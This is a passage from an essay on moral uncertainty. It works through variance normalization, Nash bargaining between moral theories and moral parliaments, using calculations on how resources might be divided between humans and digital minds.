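and applies MEC to the new values. Subtracting μ moves every option by the same amount, so it never affects the choice, and dividing by σ does all the work. If a theory values all options equally, σ is zero and she leaves the theory as it is.

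The case against equal range concerns theories that spread their options differently across their ranges. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony up to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which acts are either permissible or wrong, and all wrong acts are about equally bad. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Under equal range, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. Variance normalization scales down the absolutist theory's values relative to the utilitarian theory's, because the absolutist theory's options cluster at the two ends of its range,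 while most of the utilitarian theory's options lie close together in the middle.

This example counts against equal range only if the range covers everything a theory could ever have to assess. Lockhart's version covers only the options in the decision at hand. At the door, Sophie can only lie or not lie, so rescaling makes the difference between those two options the same size for every theory. She therefore lies, because she has 99% credence that lying is better.

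Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two formal arguments. One treats a theory's values for a list of options as a point in space, with one axis for each option. Theories that value all the options equally lie on a line and can never affect a decision, so a theory's distance from that line is a natural measure of its influence. With two options, a theory that values them at −4 and 1 lies five times as far from the line as a theory that values them at 3 and 4. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of a theory's values, so giving theories equal distance means giving them equal variance. But if distance is instead the largest gap along any one axis, the same argument supports Lockhart's equal range.

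The other argument borrows the idea of voting power from the study of elections. If nobody knows how the rest of a person's credence is divided, adding a little credence to any theory should improve the decision by the same expected amount, as judged by that theory. Only variance normalization achieves this. If one considers only the chance of changing the decision, not how much the change matters, the argument favours a different measure of spread, the average gap between pairs of options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it is the only method that both arguments can support, and because it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each.

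### When its defenders would use it

MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization only for theories that assign numerical values but cannot be compared with one another. When only some theories can be compared, the decision-maker puts those on their common scale and rescales them as a group. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest scoring each option by how many others rank below it, minus how many rank above it, and then rescaling the scores.

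They reject the idea that equal variance shows how theories actually compare. Consider two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. On both, a world with 100 humans is worth 100. Adding 800 animals makes no difference on the humans-only theory but raises the value to 500 on the other, which counts each animal as half a human. If the second theory is rescaled so that its range matches the first, the 500 becomes 100 and the 100 humans are worth only 20. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would then have to conclude that humans matter a fifth as much as she had thought, and equalizing variance has the same fault.

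The standard case can be like this, with digital minds in place of animals. Suppose the human-favouring theory is total utilitarianism restricted to humans, and digital minds are r times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare. The two theories agree about what human welfare is worth, so K is r − 1. MacAskill and colleagues would then apply MEC without rescaling, and digital minds' interests would outweigh human ones if K were large. They would have reason to rescale if the human-favouring theory rested on something with no counterpart in utilitarianism, such as special duties to one's own kind, and the two theories had no common scale (a question for a later section).

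Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also raise the possibility of rescaling theories even when someone knows how they compare, so that a theory with extreme stakes does not have too much influence. They compare this to damping a utility monster's preferences when combining the preferences of many people. They take no position on whether this is justified, but it is the use of rescaling that would protect human interests from being swamped.

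### The standard case with equal spread

Suppose that every human share x from 0 to 1 is available and that the options are spread evenly, so any two stretches of equal length have equal weight. On the linear version of the human-favouring theory, a division is worth x, which has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289. On the impartial theory it is worth K(1 − x), with a standard deviation of K/√12. Dividing each value by its standard deviation gives a total of

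0.9 × √12 × x + 0.1 × √12 × (1 − x) = √12 × (0.1 + 0.8x)

The total no longer depends on K. It rises with x, so humans get everything and digital minds get nothing. When two linear theories favor opposite allocations, the whole budget always goes to the side preferred by the theory with more credence.

On the satiable version, a division is worth x/(x + s), with s = 1/90,000. It falls short of 1 by s/(x + s), so the variance of the value equals the variance of this shortfall. The average shortfall over all values of x is s × ln((1 + s)/s), or about 0.000127. The average squared shortfall is s/(1 + s), or about 0.0000111. Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives a variance of about 0.0000111 and a standard deviation of 0.00333. The quantity to maximize is

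0.9 × [x/(x + s)] / 0.00333 + 0.1 × (1 − x) / 0.289

The first term rises at a rate of 0.9s/[0.00333(x + s)²], and the second falls at a constant rate of 0.1/0.289. Setting these equal gives

(x + s)² = 9s × (0.289/0.00333) ≈ 0.0001 × 86.7 = 0.00867

so x + s is about 0.0931, and humans get about 9.3%.

| Method | Human share, linear | Human share, satiable | Human-favouring value secured, satiable |
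|---|---|---|---|
| MEC, K = 1,000 | 0 | 0.03% | 96% |
| Equal range | 100% | 1.0% | 99.9% |
| Equal variance, options spread evenly | 100% | 9.3% | 99.99% |

Equal variance gives humans about nine times as much as equal range does. Digital minds lose 8.3% of all resources, and value on the human-favouring theory rises by a tenth of a percentage point. This happens because nearly every division is almost perfect on the satiable theory, and only those that leave humans with next to nothing are bad. Its values therefore have a tiny standard deviation compared with their range, and dividing by it magnifies the differences between them. The result is the same as applying MEC with K equal to about 1/87. It is hard to see why a theory should get more influence because nearly every option is fine on it.

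The division still depends on credence. If the decision-maker raised her credence in the impartial theory to 50%, the human share on the satiable version would fall from 9.3% to 3.1%. Under MEC, the irreplaceable-human-line theory reversed the result with 1% credence and stakes a million times higher. After rescaling, its higher stakes give it no extra influence, and on the linear version it only adds its 1% to the human side.

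But K partly reflects facts about the world, and rescaling discards those too. Suppose again that K is r − 1. If engineers made digital minds a million times cheaper to run, the human share would stay at 9.3%. If digital minds were only 0.01% more efficient than humans, MEC would leave humans with practically everything, because under the impartial theory it would hardly matter who got the resources. Equal variance would still give digital minds 90.7%.

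### How the list of options changes the answer

A government is more likely to choose from a short list of policies than from every possible division. Suppose there are three policies: humans get everything, digital minds get everything, or humans get 0.01% and digital minds get the rest. On the satiable theory, these are worth 1 (to four decimal places), 0 and 0.9. On the impartial theory, if its best policy is worth 1, they are worth 0, 1 and 0.9999. The standard deviation is 0.450 for the satiable theory and 0.471 for the impartial theory.

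The two leading options are giving humans everything and the compromise. Compared with giving humans everything, the compromise loses 0.1 on the human-favouring theory, which becomes 0.9 × 0.1/0.450 = 0.200 after rescaling and weighting by credence. The corresponding gain on the impartial theory is 0.1 × 0.9999/0.471 = 0.212. The compromise therefore scores slightly higher, but it would score lower if credence in the impartial theory were below about 9.5%.

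The result changes if we add a fourth policy, which spends all resources on running digital minds in misery. It is worth 0 on the human-favouring theory, because humans get nothing, and −100 on the impartial theory. Although no one would choose this policy, adding it raises the standard deviation of the impartial theory's values from 0.471 to 43.6, so the gain from the compromise shrinks from 0.212 to 0.002. The loss on the human-favouring side hardly changes, at 0.189, so the best policy is now to give humans everything. The compromise would win only if credence in the impartial theory were above 90%. At 10% credence, even a value of −1 for the fourth policy would have changed the result.

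| Policies on the list | Best policy at 10% credence in the impartial theory | Credence above which the compromise wins |
|---|---|---|
| All to humans; compromise | All to humans | 50% |
| The same, plus all to digital minds | Compromise | 9.5% |
| The same three, with "all to humans" listed twice | All to humans | 10.6% |
| The original three, plus misery for digital minds | All to humans | 90% |

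The third row shows a flaw that the weights m(A) can fix. Suppose someone lists two equally good ways of administering the policy of giving humans everything as separate policies. If each has the same weight as the other policies, the compromise loses. MacAskill and colleagues would split the original policy's weight between the two versions, and the compromise then wins as before.

That solves the problem of duplicates, but someone still has to choose the weights. The seemingly neutral choice of spreading the options evenly over x puts 99% of the weight on divisions that give humans more than 1%. One could instead spread them evenly across orders of magnitude, from a millionth to the whole, so that the range from 0.01% to 0.1% has as much weight as the range from 10% to 100%. The standard deviations on the satiable and impartial theories are then about 0.286 and 0.176, and the human share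 falls from 9.3% to 0.8%, even though neither the moral theories nor anyone's credences have changed. This dependence on the choice of weights is a serious gap in the method for a decision-maker who cares about the difference between 1% and 9% of all resources.

A natural fix for the problem with the misery policy is to measure the spread only over undominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. The misery policy is worse than the compromise on both theories, so it drops out. The standard deviations then return to 0.450 and 0.471, and the compromise wins again.

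This works against options that are bad for everyone, but not against terrible options that benefit someone. Suppose the fourth policy gives humans everything and also forces digital minds to work for them in misery, so it is worth 1.01 on the human-favouring theory and −100 on the impartial one. No other option dominates it, because it is the best one for humans. The standard deviations become 0.422 and 43.6, and giving humans everything wins once more. Although the decision-maker rejects the forced labour, having it on the list still prevents the compromise from winning. This policy is also more realistic than one that is bad for everyone, since somebody might profit from it.

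Some dependence of this kind may be unavoidable. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that a normalization can be unaffected by irrelevant options only if it ignores unanimous verdicts or lets one theory decide the outcome.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that their method violates *contraction consistency*, the requirement that removing options nobody would choose should not change which of the others is best. They are unsure how serious this is. One reason to want the requirement in elections is that voters can otherwise gain by misreporting their preferences. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories are not agents and cannot lie, so a person who misstates a theory's ranking deceives only herself. That may be enough for someone deliberating alone, but in a government, people with their own interests draw up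 the list of policies, and any of them could add a terrible option to influence the result.

### Available options or all possible ones

The method described so far is the *narrow* version, which measures the spread over only the options in the decision at hand. A *broad* version would fix each theory's scale once, using all the decisions a person might face. The two main defences of variance normalization differ on which version to use. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively choose the narrow one, partly because people can use it, whereas hardly anyone could place an option within the distribution of all conceivable options.

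Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version. Their weights come from a person's prior probabilities of facing different decisions, before she has learned anything about the world. They acknowledge that this is difficult to apply, but they want to say what makes a choice correct, and they treat which rules people should try to follow as a separate question.

They also prove that any narrow method can produce circular choices. When there are only two options, each theory has a better one and a worse one, and there is nothing left to rescale. The method then picks the option with more credence behind it, which is the rule that led Ursula through her circle of swaps.

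Such methods can also cause harm over a series of decisions. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson gives up the approach he once defended because it can lead to a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices on every theory the person finds possible. He argues that the problem extends to variance normalization. Under the narrow version, it could arise when a person has equal credence in three theories and faces three proposals in turn. Each proposal is a gain of 1 on two theories and a loss of 3 on the third, and the loss falls on a different theory each time. She accepts all three, since two thirds of her credence favours each, and ends up with a net loss of 1 on every theory. With one fixed scale for all three decisions, she would have rejected at least one.

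The broad version avoids these results and allows some decisions to matter more than others on a given theory, but this means a high-stakes theory can again swamp the rest. Suppose that, measured in each theory's own standard deviations, the choice between giving humans everything and giving them nothing has stakes of 50 on the impartial theory and 5 on the linear human-favouring one. With credences of 10% and 90%, the weighted stakes are 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the impartial theory and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the human-favouring one, so digital minds get everything. These numbers are invented, but dividing resources with a vast population of new minds might well be one of the most important decisions a total utilitarian could imagine. Leaving humans with nothing would also be extraordinary on a human-favouring theory, and there is no obvious way to tell which theory's stakes would be more unusual.

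Another problem with the broad version is that total utilitarianism's variance may be infinite, because the theory puts no upper bound on value. This happens if the probability of facing stakes of at least N falls no faster than 1/N² as N grows. Dividing by an infinite standard deviation would leave the theory with no influence. MacAskill and colleagues see it as an advantage that variance, unlike range, can handle many unbounded theories, but it can do so only when extreme stakes are improbable enough.

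### Baker's argument against normalization

Narrow normalization does prevent fanaticism in a simple choice. In one of Baker's examples, two options are worth 10 and 5 on a moderate theory with credence 0.99999, but 5 and a million on a fanatical theory with credence 0.00001. Their expected values are about 10 and 15, so the second option wins under MEC. Rescaling makes the gap between the options the same size on both theories, so the moderate theory's much higher credence easily decides the choice in favor of the first.

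Baker objects that normalization makes MEC "entirely insensitive to intuitive differences in moral stakes". He imagines a person who divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of what people in rich countries owe to the poor and Dudeism, a light-hearted religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches that people should take it easy. Intuitively, she should put far more of her time and money into helping others than into bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. But normalization gives theories with equal credence equal influence, so Dudeism counts as much as Singer's view. Baker doubts that any rule based on maximizing an expected value can respond to stakes without becoming fanatical.

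Baker is right about the linear standard case. Humans get everything whether K is 1 or a trillion, and would still get everything if credence in the impartial theory rose to 49%, exactly as my favourite theory recommends. In the satiable case, Baker's "entirely" is too strong if it also covers stakes within a theory. Equal variance takes account of how little humans lose by giving up most of the resources, which is why it arrives at 9.3% and my favourite theory does not. But K still has no effect, and K is the stakes difference Baker has in mind.

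MacAskill and colleagues restrict the method to incomparable theories, which suggests a reply. The judgement that Singer's view has more at stake than Dudeism is itself an intertheoretic comparison. If it is correct, the two theories are comparable, and the person should use MEC without rescaling. If there is no fact about how they compare, rescaling doesn't ignore any real difference in stakes. This seems to me a good defence of variance normalization as a fallback, but it means that normalization can't prevent fanaticism. Swamping arises only when one theory's stakes really are larger than another's, and the restriction rules out rescaling in those cases.

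The broad version allows a different reply, since it can treat one decision as more important than another on the same theory. But it still cannot give Singer's view higher stakes than Dudeism overall, which Baker's example requires. It also makes swamping possible again, as the 50-to-5 example showed.

The rule Baker describes ignores K, which may appeal to people who want to protect human interests, because under MEC an enormous K can leave humans with nothing. But the rule would also ignore K if digital minds stood to lose far more than humans, and few people would accept that in the case of the starving strangers in Singer's argument. Baker suggests that a rule with a different structure may do better, and mentions moral parliaments, in which delegates representing each theory debate and bargain over what to do.

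## Bargaining between moral theories

A buyer and a seller can agree on the price of a house without knowing which of them cares more about the outcome. Each only needs to know which deals she would accept and which of those she prefers. If moral theories could be treated as bargainers in the same way, a person could combine them without a common unit of value, and no theory would win merely because its stakes were large. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) turned this idea into a rule in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, using a solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

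### The Nash solution

The players in their model are the moral theories in which the decision-maker has some credence. We can picture each theory as having a representative who cares only about what that theory values. The representatives choose among the options open to the decision-maker, including lotteries between them. For example, if she can give humans everything or nothing, she can also toss a coin to decide which. Under each theory, the value of a lottery must be the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes. This excludes some theories, such as those with cyclic rankings (A above B, B above C, and C above A), but MEC has the same limitation.

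The model also needs a *disagreement point*, the outcome against which the rule measures each theory's gains. In bargaining between people, this is what happens if the talks fail. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point according to every theory. Someone with little to lose from failed talks can hold out for better terms, and a theory likewise gets better terms if disagreement is not very bad according to that theory.

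Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions from which Nash derived his solution. Rescaling one bargainer's values must not change the result. No other option may be better than the chosen one for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest. Bargainers in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that the bargainers would not have chosen must make no difference. The only rule that meets all four is to multiply the bargainers' gains and choose the option with the largest product. Given a choice between gains of 4 and 4 and gains of 2 and 6, the rule selects 4 and 4, because 16 is more than 12.

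Theories with different credences are not in identical positions, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the asymmetric version of the rule, which raises each gain to the power of the theory's credence. The decision-maker picks the option A that maximizes

[CW₁(A) − d₁]^p₁ × [CW₂(A) − d₂]^p₂ × … × [CWₙ(A) − dₙ]^pₙ

where d₁ is the value of the disagreement point on the first theory, and so on.

If we multiply all the values on a theory with 10% credence by 1,000, the gain on that theory becomes 1,000 times larger for every option. Every option's product then grows by the same factor, 1,000^0.1, or about 2, so the same option still has the largest product. Adding a constant to a theory's values doesn't change the result either, because the constant cancels when we subtract d. The rule also avoids the problem of counting theories, since splitting one theory into several copies has no effect. Ten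 copies with 9% credence each contribute ten factors of gain^0.09, which multiply to gain^0.9, the same as a single theory with 90% credence.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

p₁ × log[CW₁(A) − d₁] + p₂ × log[CW₂(A) − d₂] + … + pₙ × log[CWₙ(A) − dₙ]

The two expressions are largest for the same option. So the Nash rule, like MEC, maximizes an average weighted by credence, but it averages the logarithms of the gains instead of the gains themselves. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 2% of the possible gain counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. As a gain shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so if some option gives every theory a gain, the rule avoids leaving any theory with none, however low its credence.

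In the lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves points out that the rule gives almost no guidance once a person has any credence in a theory on which everything is equally good. The gain on that theory is zero whatever she does, so every option has a product of zero. The obvious fix is to leave the theory out, since it gives no reason to prefer one option to another.

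### The standard case

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's simplest disagreement point, the *anti-utopia point*, gives each theory its own worst outcome, even if no possible outcome is worst for both. In the standard case, it is worth 0 on the human-favouring theory, as if humans got nothing, and 0 on the impartial theory, as if digital minds got nothing.

On the linear version, the decision-maker maximizes

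x^0.9 × [K(1 − x)]^0.1

K^0.1 multiplies every division's score equally, so we can drop it. The logarithm of the rest is 0.9 log x + 0.1 log(1 − x), which is highest where 0.9/x = 0.1/(1 − x). That gives x = 0.9, so humans get 90% and digital minds get 10%, whether K is 1 or a trillion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove more generally that when two theories rank two options in opposite ways, and the only other choices are mixtures of the two, bargaining from the anti-utopia point leads to a mixture in proportion to the credence in each theory.

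The rule also removes the reversal that the irreplaceable-human-line theory caused under MEC. That theory's millionfold stakes drop out of the calculation, just as K did, and humans still get 90%.

On the satiable version, the quantity to maximize is

[x/(x + s)]^0.9 × (1 − x)^0.1

The peak is where 0.9s/[x(x + s)] = 0.1/(1 − x), or x² + 10sx − 9s = 0. With s = 1/90,000, x is about 0.0099, so humans get roughly 1% of resources. On the human-favouring theory, that achieves 99.9% of the possible value. If credence in the impartial theory rose to 50%, humans would get about 0.33% of resources, which would still achieve 99.7%.

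The 1% is almost the same as the share under equal-range rescaling, because both theories come close to their best possible values here, and near those values a logarithm is nearly linear. The two rules differ on the linear version, where equal range gives humans everything and the Nash rule leaves a tenth for digital minds. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Harry Lloyd, who co-wrote the 2025 article, notes that the Nash rule divides resources in proportion to credence when both theories are linear, but often does not otherwise. The satiable case is an extreme example, in which the human-favouring theory has 90% of the credence but receives 1% of the resources because a small share is enough to satisfy it.

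### Where the protection comes from

All these results depend on the anti-utopia point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention several alternatives. One is the *random dictator*, a lottery that selects each theory with probability equal to its credence, after which the decision-maker does whatever is best according to the selected theory. Another is an outcome fixed independently of the theories, such as doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer to divide the resources among the theories in proportion to their credences, with each share used in whatever way is best according to its theory.

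| Disagreement point | Human share, linear | Human share, satiable |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome on each theory | 90% | 1.0% |
| Lottery: 90% chance of all to humans, 10% of all to digital minds | 90% | 3.0% |
| Humans keep 90%, digital minds 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Humans keep everything | 100% | 100% |
| As in the first row, but worse on the human-favouring theory by nine whole budgets | 0 | 0.3% |

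The third and fourth rows follow because the budget is fixed. Any change that gives one side more gives the other side less, so if the disagreement point is an actual division, no other division is acceptable on both theories. Taking the status quo as the disagreement point therefore confirms the status quo, whoever holds the resources.

The last row shows the protection failing. Suppose that on the linear human-favouring theory disagreement is worse than humans getting nothing, by c times the value of the whole budget. It might involve great human suffering, for example. On the impartial theory it is still as bad as digital minds getting nothing. The rule then maximizes (x + c)^0.9 × (1 − x)^0.1, which peaks where 0.9/(x + c) = 0.1/(1 − x), so

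x = 0.9 − 0.1c

Each unit of c lowers the human share by a tenth of the budget, so the share reaches zero at c = 9. K no longer matters, but c has a very similar effect. Under MEC, humans also got nothing once K passed 9, though their share fell to zero all at once instead of gradually. In the satiable version, the human share reaches zero only at c = 810,000, which is also the value of K at which it reached zero under MEC.

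The opposite case gives a stranger result. Suppose c is zero and disagreement is worse for digital minds than getting nothing, by e times the value the impartial theory assigns to the whole budget. The human share on the linear version is then 0.9(1 + e), so humans get everything once e reaches one ninth. The more misery digital minds would face in the imagined breakdown, the less they receive. Bargaining between people works this way because a party with more to lose from a breakdown, such as a trade union with no strike fund, has less bargaining power. But this is hard to defend as an account of what a person ought to do when she is unsure about morality.

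Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition for a low-credence theory to win outright. Suppose option A is better on theory 1, option B is better on theory 2, and the only other choices are lotteries between A and B. The rule selects B if

p₂/p₁ > [CW₁(A) − CW₁(B)] / [CW₁(B) − d₁] × [CW₂(B) − d₂] / [CW₂(B) − CW₂(A)]

The first fraction on the right compares how much worse B is than A with how much better B is than disagreement, both according to theory 1. It is small when disagreement would be terrible on theory 1. The other fraction is close to 1 when disagreement is about as bad as A on theory 2. In the linear standard case, A gives humans everything and B gives digital minds everything, so the condition becomes 1/9 > 1/c, or c > 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is unclear whether the condition holds in the cases that make people worry about fanaticism, such as that of someone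 who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but devotes her life to them because there are so many.

In a dispute between a government and a union, one can investigate what would happen if talks broke down. Here the bargainers are theories inside one decision-maker, and nothing would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the talk of bargaining "only metaphorical" and propose choosing whichever disagreement point makes the rule's verdicts satisfactory. But someone who chooses the point because it leaves humans with 90% cannot then cite the bargaining model as support for that share. If digital minds and humans were actually negotiating, there would be a real disagreement point, but it would reflect which side could hurt the other more.

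Kaczmarek and colleagues at least offer an independent reason for their choice, namely that each theory is entitled to its share of the decision-maker's resources. The next section covers whether theories can have entitlements.

The list of options can also affect the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme with four applications and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

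| Application | All-species view | Humans-only view |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two views. Without the rat research, the worst values are 10 on the all-species view and 0 on the other. Eradicating the disease yields gains of 5 and 9, whose product, 45, is the highest available. Adding the rat research, which Abdullah would never fund, lowers the worst value on the all-species view to −50. The disease project now scores 65 × 9 = 585 and the cash transfers score 60 × 10 = 600, so he should switch to the cash transfers.

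To prevent this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst values only from undominated options, which makes the disease project win again. The same repair worked for variance normalization, but in both cases it fails to exclude the forced-labour policy, because no option dominates that policy. With the numbers used earlier, the policy makes disagreement worse for digital minds by 100 budgets, and humans already get everything at one ninth of a budget.

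### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two further objections to the rule. In one, Jenny has two independent decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in a common-sense theory. Each theory treats one of the decisions as much more important than the other. In this table, the utilitarian value comes first.

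| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats both issues as one decision, she has four options. The worst value on each theory is −10. Measured from there, letting two die and funding extinction-risk work yields a gain of 19 on each theory, while an option that is best on a single theory yields 20 on that theory and 0 on the other. The Nash rule picks the first of these, a compromise that follows each theory on the issue that matters more according to that theory.

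If she takes the decisions one at a time, each has two options, and the rule requires her to toss a fair coin both times, so she has an even chance of killing someone. The four combinations are equally likely, and their average value is 0 on both theories, compared with 9 for the compromise. Gustafsson found the same kind of fault in variance normalization.

MEC gives the same answer whether Jenny takes the decisions together or separately, as long as neither issue affects the value of the other. Under the Nash rule, the answer can depend on how she groups them, so she has to know how much to treat as one decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the largest possible model, covering everything a person might ever do, is the most fundamental but completely impractical, and that any smaller model is arbitrary.

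Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the boundary need not be arbitrary, because a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time. Hardly anyone can decide the rest of her life at once, but Jenny can easily decide two questions together, so she should choose the compromise. They also point out that variance normalization has its own small-worlds problem.

The reply seems right about Jenny, but it makes the answer depend on the decision-maker's ability to plan. A government that can bind itself for a century and one that can only pass annual budgets would divide resources differently, even with the same credences and facts. Lloyd goes further in his own proposal, which differs from the Nash rule. He imagines theories making contracts about future decisions, so that one gives up influence now in return for influence later. He adds that the decision-maker should recalculate these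 contracts using her current evidence and credences, so that her past beliefs do not govern her. This requires modelling every decision she has faced so far.

### One grand settlement or many small ones

Bundling matters a great deal when humans and digital minds share more than one kind of resource. Suppose there are two, Earth and everything beyond it. On the linear human-favouring theory, 90% of the value at stake depends on who gets Earth. On the impartial theory, 99% depends on who gets the resources beyond it. The credences in these theories are again 90% and 10%, and disagreement is the worst outcome on each theory.

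If the rule divides each resource separately, humans get 90% of each and digital minds get 10%. This achieves 90% of the possible value on the human-favouring theory and 10% on the impartial one. If the rule divides the resources together, humans get all of Earth and digital minds get everything else. This still achieves 90% on the human-favouring theory, but 99% on the impartial one. Dividing the resources together is better for digital minds and no worse for humans because it allows them to trade shares of Earth for shares of the rest, which separate decisions rule out.

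With only one kind of resource, there is nothing to trade, and the linear version gives humans 90% no matter how the decision-maker divides the budget. The satiable version behaves very differently. Suppose she divides the budget into equal slices and settles them one at a time, taking into account what humans already have. For each slice, the disagreement point is that neither side gets any of it.

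| How she divides the budget | Human share, linear | Human share, satiable |
|---|---|---|
| In one settlement | 90% | 1.0% |
| In 10 slices | 90% | 73% |
| In 100 slices | 90% | 88% |

By the second or third slice, humans already have almost everything they could want, but each further slice would still benefit them slightly. The rule ignores how slight this benefit is when comparing it with the benefit to digital minds. A hundred small settlements raise the value on the human-favouring theory from 99.9% of its maximum to 99.999%, but lower the value on the impartial theory from 99% to about 12%. MEC with K = 1,000 would give humans their 0.03% out of the first slice and nothing from the rest, the same total as in one decision.

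Governments mostly allocate resources in small pieces, through yearly budgets, permits and contracts. Anyone who wanted humans to keep nearly everything would have an incentive to preserve this piecemeal approach, while anyone representing digital minds would press for a single settlement. Kaczmarek and colleagues' principle would favour the settlement wherever a government can make one, but a single government may well be unable to decide how resources are divided for the whole future.

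### Splitting the budget and tossing for it

The other objection concerns one of the Nash rule's main attractions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, a donor who is unsure how much animal suffering matters compared with human poverty. Many people in his position want to split their money between the two causes. MEC recommends splitting only if extra money does less and less good on at least one of the theories, or if the two causes tie. The Nash rule splits the money in proportion to credence even when each extra pound does as much good as the last.

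But under the Nash rule, James could just as well toss a weighted coin and give the whole sum to the winner. In the linear standard case, a guaranteed 90% share for humans and a 90% chance of humans getting everything are both worth 0.9 on the human-favouring theory and 0.1K on the impartial theory. Their products are equal, so the rule ranks them equally, although the coin toss has a one-in-ten chance of leaving humans with nothing.

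If the resources cannot be divided, the rule favors a weighted coin toss. Giving humans everything for certain leaves the impartial theory with no gain, so the product of the two theories' gains is zero, while the toss gives both theories an expected gain. Greaves applies this to someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than refraining, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is seriously wrong. Under the rule, that person should eat meat with 90% probability, however serious the wrong might be.

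Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin. If they are right, the rule does not explain the appeal of splitting. They suggest that either extra money has diminishing value, in which case MEC can also recommend splitting, or splitting is not better.

Lloyd is not sure that he shares Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's intuition about the coin. They also consider the defence that if thousands of donors each tossed a coin, the donations as a whole would be split. They answer that this uses a rule for one person's moral uncertainty to solve a problem of coordination between people. It also would not help with a single, irreversible division, since there is only one toss. With a thousand separate tosses, each for a thousandth of the budget, humans would very probably get between 88% and 92%. Lloyd would use separate lotteries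 like these for resources that come in indivisible units, but in the linear version the Nash rule ranks the thousand tosses and the single toss equally.

Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that when the imaginary bargaining ends in a lottery, the decision-maker could skip the lottery and do whatever was most likely to win it. In an all-or-nothing choice between humans and digital minds, humans would then get everything, as they do under My Favourite Theory. They leave open whether this is better than holding the lottery. In their test case, a person has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers. One of the three co-authors finds it plausible to let a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing decide, and another finds this "wildly unattractive".

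Splitting and tossing no longer tie on the satiable version of the human-favouring theory. The toss is worth 0.9 on that theory and 0.1K on the impartial one, while a guaranteed 1% share for humans is worth 0.999 and 0.99K, so the guaranteed share is better on both. One could fairly say that the objection counts more against the linear theory than against the rule, because it is odd for a theory that favours humans to treat a certain loss of a tenth as no better than a one-in-ten risk of losing everything. But the linear theory is also the one on which the worst-outcome version of the rule leaves humans 90%. Anyone who rejects that theory to avoid the coin toss has to accept that the same rule, in a single settlement, gives humans about 1%.

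### How the authors' verdict changed

The 2019 draft tentatively concludes that the bargaining approach is inferior to at least one version of MEC. Its objections to bargaining include the small-worlds problem and the indifference to coin tosses. It says the most plausible reason to resist its conclusion is fanaticism, since a low-credence theory finds it somewhat harder to dominate under the Nash rule than under MEC. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves still tentatively prefer MEC in the abstract of their 2023 working paper, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*.

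The journal version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is more balanced. In the abstract, they call it an open question which approach is better, and Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC, but "neither is it clearly inferior". The paper keeps both objections, so the change is in how much weight they get. It compares bargaining with a version of MEC that rescales theories by the structure of their values, as variance normalization does. That version ignores K as completely as the Nash rule does.

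## Moral parliaments and shares proportional to credence

The Nash rule needs a disagreement point, which moral uncertainty alone does not supply. An older proposal, the moral parliament, includes one. Delegates represent each moral theory, with more delegates for the theories a person finds more probable. If the delegates cannot reach a deal, they vote, so what each theory's delegates can expect without a deal depends on how many votes they have.

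Bostrom (2009) sketched this parliament in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord. In his example, which is close to the standard case, someone has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in moral egoism, the view that she should look after only herself. Bostrom expects her parliament mostly to serve her own interests but to give way on the issues that matter most on the utilitarian view. She might donate part of her income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly. He called the model "a kind of metaphor" and said it was not exactly correct.

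### Votes as chances of winning

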